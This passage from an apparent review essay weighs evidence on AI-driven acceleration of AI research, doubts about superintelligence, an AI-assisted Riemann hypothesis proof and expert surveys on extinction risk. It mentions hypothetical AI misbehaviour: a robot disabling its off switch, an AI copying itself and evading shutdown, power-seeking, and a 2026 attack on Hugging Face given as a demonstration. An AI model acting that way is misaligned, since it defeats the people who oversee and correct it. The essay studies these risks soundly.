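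Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis put the result anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, an overall rate of 1.9 means AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times, while 1.4 means about 1.3 times.

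Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That included much of the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this part, which matters most to the dispute with Naam, largely on trust.

The assessment still weakens two of the doubters' claims. It is evidence that at least one company has reached the stage of faster progress in Narayanan's sequence. It also counts against Naam's statement that there was no sign of acceleration, though he had less evidence available. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much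 harder to defend.

But a doubled rate of progress isn't enough to determine the exponent n. In the growth model, capability grows at the rate k·Aⁿ⁻¹, so with n = 1.2 the rate would double only after capability had risen 32-fold. A company that puts thousands of AI agents to work on research for the first time might get the same doubling at once because k rises, with no acceleration afterwards. Distinguishing the two cases would require checking whether the rate keeps rising when staff and computing power don't.

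### What forecasters made of the doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it implies an enormous speed-up in researchers' own work. She reasons that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow by a factor of 4 to 9. Good ideas are also being used up faster, which raises her rough estimate to a factor of 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

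Cotra takes this as a warning that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. The same arithmetic also gives the doubters some support, because if a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, experiments and harder problems offset most of the gain, as Chollet's argument about bottlenecks would suggest.

Kokotajlo's group changed its forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI put events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Before the assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would prefer such an AI to a team of the world's best human researchers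 working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecast also draws on several simple extrapolations of recent trends, which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher but rely on much the same two years of data from a few companies. The group tried to work out why its model had been so wrong and reached no strong conclusion, which is a reason to be cautious about the corrected model too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is at least as worried about the outcome, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

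In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who has long studied how an intelligence explosion might unfold, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Readers had drawn the two conclusions together. Labour has sped up while the growth of computing power has not. A doubling in the pace of progress under those conditions rules out the view that computing power already prevents any large gain. It doesn't rule out a shortage of computing power that takes effect a little later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. He adds that full automation would make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion, and thinks the world is not ready for that either.

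### Routes that need no explosion

Even if those who doubt an intelligence explosion are right, superintelligence may still arrive. In their June 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get there from AGI: recursive improvement, continuing to scale up existing systems, discovering a different kind of AI, and combining large numbers of AI agents into a collective that outperforms any human organisation. More than one could happen at once.

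The case for scaling starts from trends that don't require AI to do any research. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of the same computing power. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion.

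They also discuss frictions that could slow each route. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year forever, because it would eventually exceed the whole economy. High-quality training data may run out, although systems might learn from data they generate through practice in simulations or in the world. The most serious friction may be diminishing returns. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a tenfold increase each year yields only one step a year, and progress is steady instead of explosive. If capability instead grows in proportion to computing power, it rises exponentially.

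In finite systems, growth that starts out explosive usually slows and levels off in an S-shaped curve. Early on, such a curve looks like one that never levels off, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where AI research would begin to slow. It could slow below the human level or far above it, and people who doubt superintelligence would be proved right only if it slowed below. Genewein and colleagues also think that even a system far above the human level would not be all-powerful, as it might not be able to cure ageing or build whatever it liked out of atoms.

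### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun expects superhuman machines, but he has argued for years that companies won't create them by building larger language models. Most of the researchers who answered a 2025 AAAI survey also doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. LeCun's reasons are more specific and concern how these models produce text, what they learn from and how they plan.

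Suppose that each token, or fragment of text, that a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, independently of the others. The chance that an answer of L tokens stays correct is then

(1 − e)ᴸ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens about 37%, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that long chains of reasoning were bound to fail and that more training could not fix this.

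The formula is correct, but its assumptions have become less realistic. Newer models reread their work, notice mistakes and start again, so an error isn't necessarily irreversible. The formula also sets no lower limit on the error rate e, and halving e doubles the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is about 0.69/e. According to METR figures that Williams cites, the length of software task that AI can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three or four months since 2024.

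LeCun compares how children and language models learn. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, around 50 times the amount of text used to train the largest language models at the time. He thinks that people learn from this data how objects move and what follows from their actions, and that most of this knowledge never appears in writing. Critics reply that blind children become just as intelligent with far less visual data. But blind children can also touch, hear and act, which language models trained only on text cannot do, so the reply weakens LeCun's estimate of the data gap more than his conclusion that text leaves out most of this knowledge.

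He also objects that a language model uses the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is, and does not plan by predicting the results of different actions. Developers have partly answered this by training models to write out long chains of reasoning, which lets the models use more computation on harder problems. LeCun considers this kind of search through words a poor substitute for planning with a model of the world. He may well be right about a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. His arguments, apart from the one about accumulating errors, should apply least to mathematics, because people write down almost all of it.

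### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of doubt

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. It followed a year of similar results. Genewein and colleagues list OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that AI produced in a single batch.

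These proofs contradict several doubts about AI. One is that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already written. Turing listed "do something really new" among the things people said a machine could never do, and a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is new by any ordinary standard. LeCun's claim that errors must ruin long chains of reasoning has also turned out to be wrong in this field. The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines, which no system could have produced correctly without a way to find and repair its mistakes.

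Forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Williams recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025.

The proofs don't strictly refute Lucas and Penrose, because their argument concerned a statement that a given formal system cannot prove, and a proof in Lean is a proof within a formal system. But anyone who drew the broader lesson from Penrose that machines lack the insight needed for great mathematics now has to explain how a machine helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

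Other doubts are still reasonable. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof quickly and with certainty, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever passes. Nobody can check a new cancer drug or an economic policy that way. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research and other easily checked work, from the broad ones that most of the economy depends on. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones. AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and medicine, since a company can measure whether a new training method works but may have to pay for a large experiment to do so.

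A doubter can also point to Alpöge's part in the work. He guided the approach until, in words Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That fits Narayanan's picture of people who do the work between tasks, but the support is fragile because the human share was shrinking even during one proof. The proof does much less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption, since a result about prime numbers doesn't make hospitals or ministries change their procedures faster.

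### Speed and scale

Williams published his essay two days after the Riemann proof. He divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each prediction includes both a direction for AI progress and a claim about how fast and how far it will go.

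Williams is himself sceptical about the speed and scale of the predicted change. He thinks extraordinary predictions need extraordinary evidence, and this would be the largest and fastest change in human history. But he knows of no decisive argument against the superintelligence perspective. He thinks the best objections show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than believers expect.

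This describes Naam well. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, made a similar point in his introduction. He was agnostic about the explosion but thought that the AI of 2040 would look godlike whether or not one happened first. The description also fits LeCun if the direction is towards superhuman AI in general, though he thinks the leading companies are taking the wrong approach. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor less well. They expect AI to become far more advanced and decline to predict what comes after that, which sounds like a doubt about speed. But their claim that power depends on institutions and permissions is not about speed. If it is correct, a more intelligent machine need not be more dangerous, whenever it arrives.

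The difficulty with Etzioni's 2016 survey also applies to doubters who disagree only about speed, because a later arrival lowers the risk only if people use the time to make the machine safer. Slower progress would give them more time, but how much more is hard to say, because a small change in the growth model's exponent can change a 32-fold gain in ten years into one without limit.

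## 2016 to 2026: what surveys and forecasting studies show about researchers' views

Most people who work on AI have never published an opinion about human extinction, and the few who argue about it in public may not be typical. Since 2016 several groups have tried to find out what the others think. Most AI researchers who reply to surveys expect machines to surpass people eventually and think the outcome will probably be good, though more than half also give at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. It is much harder to tell from the surveys why a researcher's estimate of the risk is low, because the same person is seldom asked both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

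### What 2,778 AI authors expected in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of these surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered to pay them for answering. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

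The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that HLMI would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the forecast from a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060.

Nearly all respondents also answered a question about the value of HLMI, in which they assumed that it will exist at some point and divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table combines results from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

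| Long-run effect of HLMI | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these net optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

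The question assumes that HLMI exists, so it measures conditional expectations. Respondents who think HLMI will never exist can't say so and must answer as if it will. But, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the answers don't quite give the conditional risk from superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked separately how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at all professions once HLMI existed, and the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. If the whole 5% for extremely bad outcomes came from futures with such AI, the risk given such AI would be 5% ÷ 0.6, or about 8%. This figure is rough because it combines medians from different questions and because weaker machines might cause some of the harm.

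Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction that did not assume HLMI. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and also 5% for the chance that this would happen within the next 100 years. The third question counted only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. It should have been no higher than the first, because every catastrophe from loss of control is also a catastrophe from AI. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording seems to have doubled the median.

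These three questions are about the overall probability, which should be lower than the probability assuming HLMI if HLMI may never arrive. Yet the median was 5% both for the value question, which assumes HLMI, and for the broadest question about extinction. Either most respondents considered HLMI almost certain in the long run, or they gave much the same number whether or not they were told to assume it, and so didn't separate the chance that HLMI arrives from the danger if it does.

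The wording of the question affected the dates even more. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. A separate group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for tasks, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

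Respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion, which held that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But assuming HLMI, the median estimates of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously. The medians had hardly changed since 2016.

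Respondents had mixed views about whether people could keep control of AI. Of eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not, which gives the optimists some support. But 61% thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI's choices. After reading Russell's warning that an advanced AI may follow a request literally and miss what people meant, 57% called this problem harder than others in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today, though 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016.

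Of those who answered a further question, 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still give extinction a 5% chance, for example if they think the public worries about the wrong kinds of AI.

### How much weight the 5% can bear

People often suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is good evidence that a small group of committed worriers did not produce the result, but the views of the 85% of researchers who never replied are unknown.

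It is also unclear which outcomes the 5% refers to. The questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. AI Impacts accepts that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the figure. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 of the extinction argument but doubts that everyone would die could still give a high number.

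People who write 5% may also not mean it. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but it addresses only the most extreme version of the doubt, because someone who typed 5% without much thought might have settled on 1% with more.

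The dates reflect opinion in late 2023. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI was already helping to solve such problems in 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but in early 2026 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

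### Do people worry less because they know less?

The AI Impacts surveys mostly collect probabilities. Field asked a much smaller sample for the reasons behind their views. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme to which Field also belonged. The table shows the share who agreed with six of Field's nine statements, followed by each group's average score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

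| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
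| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view expected AI to remain a tool without goals. They also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected self-preservation drives to emerge and gave safety a high priority. The "tool" group gives the same reasons as optimists on two of these points. It rejects step 3 of the extinction argument by saying that AI will have no goals, and step 4 by saying that we can always turn it off.

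The statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about has the same problem as Etzioni's survey, because it combines a date with a judgement about danger. A respondent who expects AGI in 2080 and worries about it has to disagree. At least 19% of respondents must have both agreed with the statement and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, since 42% held the first view and 77% the second. They may have been thinking of harm from AI that falls short of Field's demanding definition of AGI.

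Only 27% thought that existing methods can produce AGI. In a 2025 survey for an AAAI panel on the future of AI research, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Neither result shows how many researchers consider superintelligence unachievable. LeCun, for example, would agree with the majority in both surveys but still expects superhuman machines. Both surveys also predate the mathematical proofs of 2026, which might have changed some respondents' minds about what current methods can do.

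Field's best-known finding concerns instrumental convergence, the idea behind the chess robot that disables its off switch. According to the abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Either way, most of these experts did not know the idea, which is one of the main supports of the extinction argument.

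Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The correlation doesn't show who is right, because the causation may run the other way. People who find an argument plausible are more likely to keep reading about it. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation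 in that belief. A doubter could even argue that the most concerned respondents were the less informed ones, since they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test than a correlation. It randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and measured their beliefs before and after reading. Three were warnings about technology, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people finished this part, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

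In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard book talk by Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

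| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's familiarity with the topic did not correlate significantly with their estimates. Afterwards, those who knew more gave lower estimates than those who knew less, the opposite of what Field found. Newcomers who have just heard a persuasive speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a trend.

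The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. People had chosen to attend a lecture with an alarming title, and they answered under the survey's instruction to assume that nobody outside the companies would do much to impede those companies. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The study shows that an hour of argument can raise estimates, but we can learn little from it about AI researchers, and a change of mind after hearing one side's best advocate is not evidence that the advocate is right.

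### Why a top worry is not a probability

A University College London (UCL) survey seems to point the other way. Its team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control in 4.0%. The shares of all the topics add up to well over 100%, so some answers were counted under more than one topic, and at most 7.4% mentioned existential risk or alignment and control.

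Karanam presents this result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It is a fair one if the headlines imply that extinction is researchers' main worry, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction improbable. If every researcher in the survey thought there was a 10% chance of extinction and was certain that AI would spread misinformation, all of them might name misinformation as their main worry, and none would name extinction. Conversely, a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it first because it would be so much worse than anything else.

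The risks people name also depend on how soon they expect them and whether they have already seen them happen. The answers in the AI Impacts survey fit this explanation, so the two surveys can both be accurate. In 2023, 86% of its respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario, while the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or more.

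The UCL question is even less useful for distinguishing doubters from optimists, because a researcher who thinks superintelligence is impossible and one who expects it to obey could both answer "jobs".

AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey's methods in its FAQ (under the name of the lead author, O'Donovan). The response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. According to AI Impacts, the UCL team did not report any effort to reduce or measure the bias this might cause, did not make clear how it chose whom to contact, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs the rival survey, so it isn't neutral, but a low response rate is a real weakness. If researchers who worry about extinction were half as likely to reply as others, the true share would be nearly twice the published one. If they were twice as likely, it would be about half. In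 either case it would be well below 10%, so the general finding probably still holds.

Other surveys show how much the results depend on the question. In a 2022 survey cited by Grace and colleagues, 36% of computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey, 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where we will end up with AI. A newspaper could report either figure as the view of AI experts, though one person could hold both views.

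### Forecasters and experts try to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has asked people to defend their forecasts over months, whereas survey respondents may answer after only a few seconds' thought. Its first tournament, in 2022, brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The AI experts' median is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%.

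The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

One possible explanation was that they had not engaged closely enough with each other's arguments about AI, which was only one of several topics. FRI tested this with a second project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI. It found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The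 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the risk of "existential catastrophe", defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. This is narrower than the outcome in the AI Impacts question because it excludes a future in which humanity prospers but has permanently lost power to machines.

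| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and the sceptics still put the risk at about one in 800 after spending 80 hours on the subject. This counts against explaining the disagreement by unfamiliarity, which is the explanation Field suggests for AI experts in general.

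Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

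A worked example shows why the effect is so small. Imagine a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks some warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. Weighted by their chances, the two results must average out to the starting point:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

Even after the bad news, this sceptic's estimate is still far below 20%. Anyone who expects one piece of evidence to change their mind a lot, in a direction they can already predict, should have changed it already.

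The two sides also wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities or of AI seeking power. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics meant, though the METR question had a stricter standard. A sceptic who treats the attack as irrelevant would need to explain what kind of demonstration would count.

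These differences rested on assumptions that neither side could easily test. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of large mammals, many of which died out when a more intelligent species arrived. Both observations are true, and deciding which is the better guide to AI takes judgement, because no benchmark can settle it.

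One participant in the sceptical group took even low probabilities seriously, writing that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups gave similar estimates for very bad outcomes over a thousand years, but these outcomes included a halving of the population and a severe fall in well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics largely thought that the worst would come later and might be something other than extinction.

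### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April and May 2026 round. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

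The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. An 80% chance of AGI this century, half of it before 2050, comes to about 40% by 2050. News reports are likely to leave out the condition and say that "experts expect AGI by 2050". Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

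Strictly speaking, the panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would one day agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear answer but mixes a prediction about machines with one about opinions. FRI revised an earlier report from the panel after readers found an error in how it presented answers to another question of this type (discussion below FRI's *Introducing LEAP*).

The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 10 an 11% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. The average expected level had risen for both groups since the summer of 2025. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the increase among experts.

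When asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. In 2022 the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction could be read as doubt about the technology. By 2026 they expected AGI about as early as the experts did and were more hopeful about it, so their lack of alarm now looks more like optimism, at least about human-level AI. But the question covered one country over 20 years, a much milder subject than superintelligence, and most of that period comes before the panel's median date for AGI.

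### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the 2022 forecasts can now be checked. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. For four of the results, the table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
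|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, superforecasters had given these four results less than a 10% chance. This is a poor record, but all four results depend on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, so they do not underestimate every technology.

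FRI found no significant correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risks, so these errors do not by themselves discredit low estimates of extinction. The mistaken Olympiad forecasts are a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but not directly a reason to think it would be hostile, and the sceptics in the 2023 project had already given powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100.

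More recent forecasts were also mostly too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it would have been sensible to expect it in six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts, which many readers had dismissed as hype, were also too slow.

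The company leaders' record of predicting when AI capabilities would arrive is some evidence against dismissing their forecasts as salesmanship. But their own engineers were building those capabilities, and the leaders have no comparable record yet to support their predictions that AI will stay under control and cure most diseases.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what had happened by the time of ChatGPT, and judged the survey's 32 milestone forecasts "just right" on the whole. The median forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were also fairly close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model reached 40.7%, though their forecast for Cybench, which tests hacking, was 20 points too low.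 The AI 2027 scenario's own authors found that progress in 2025 was slower than they had projected. A doubter can fairly reply to Todd that 18 months is a short period to generalise from, and that some believers were also wrong.

### Does any study put both questions to the same people?

To tell doubters from optimists, a study would need each person's probability that superintelligence will arrive and their probability of catastrophe if it does. None of these studies reports both.

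FRI's project with sceptics and concerned participants comes closest. If we assume that any existential catastrophe from AI this century would come from powerful AI, we can estimate the risk each group would expect if powerful AI arrived by dividing its overall risk by its probability of powerful AI. This gives about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% ÷ 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20% ÷ 0.88). Dividing medians is only approximate, but the gap is so wide that a more exact calculation would hardly matter. The sceptics look like optimists because they thought powerful AI about as likely as the concerned group did, and differed almost entirely over what would follow.

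But "powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is far short of a machine that outperforms whole organisations of experts at nearly everything. The sceptics were optimists about human-level AI, but many of them probably doubted that superintelligence would come this century, since they did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world until 2450. Some argued that a machine would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

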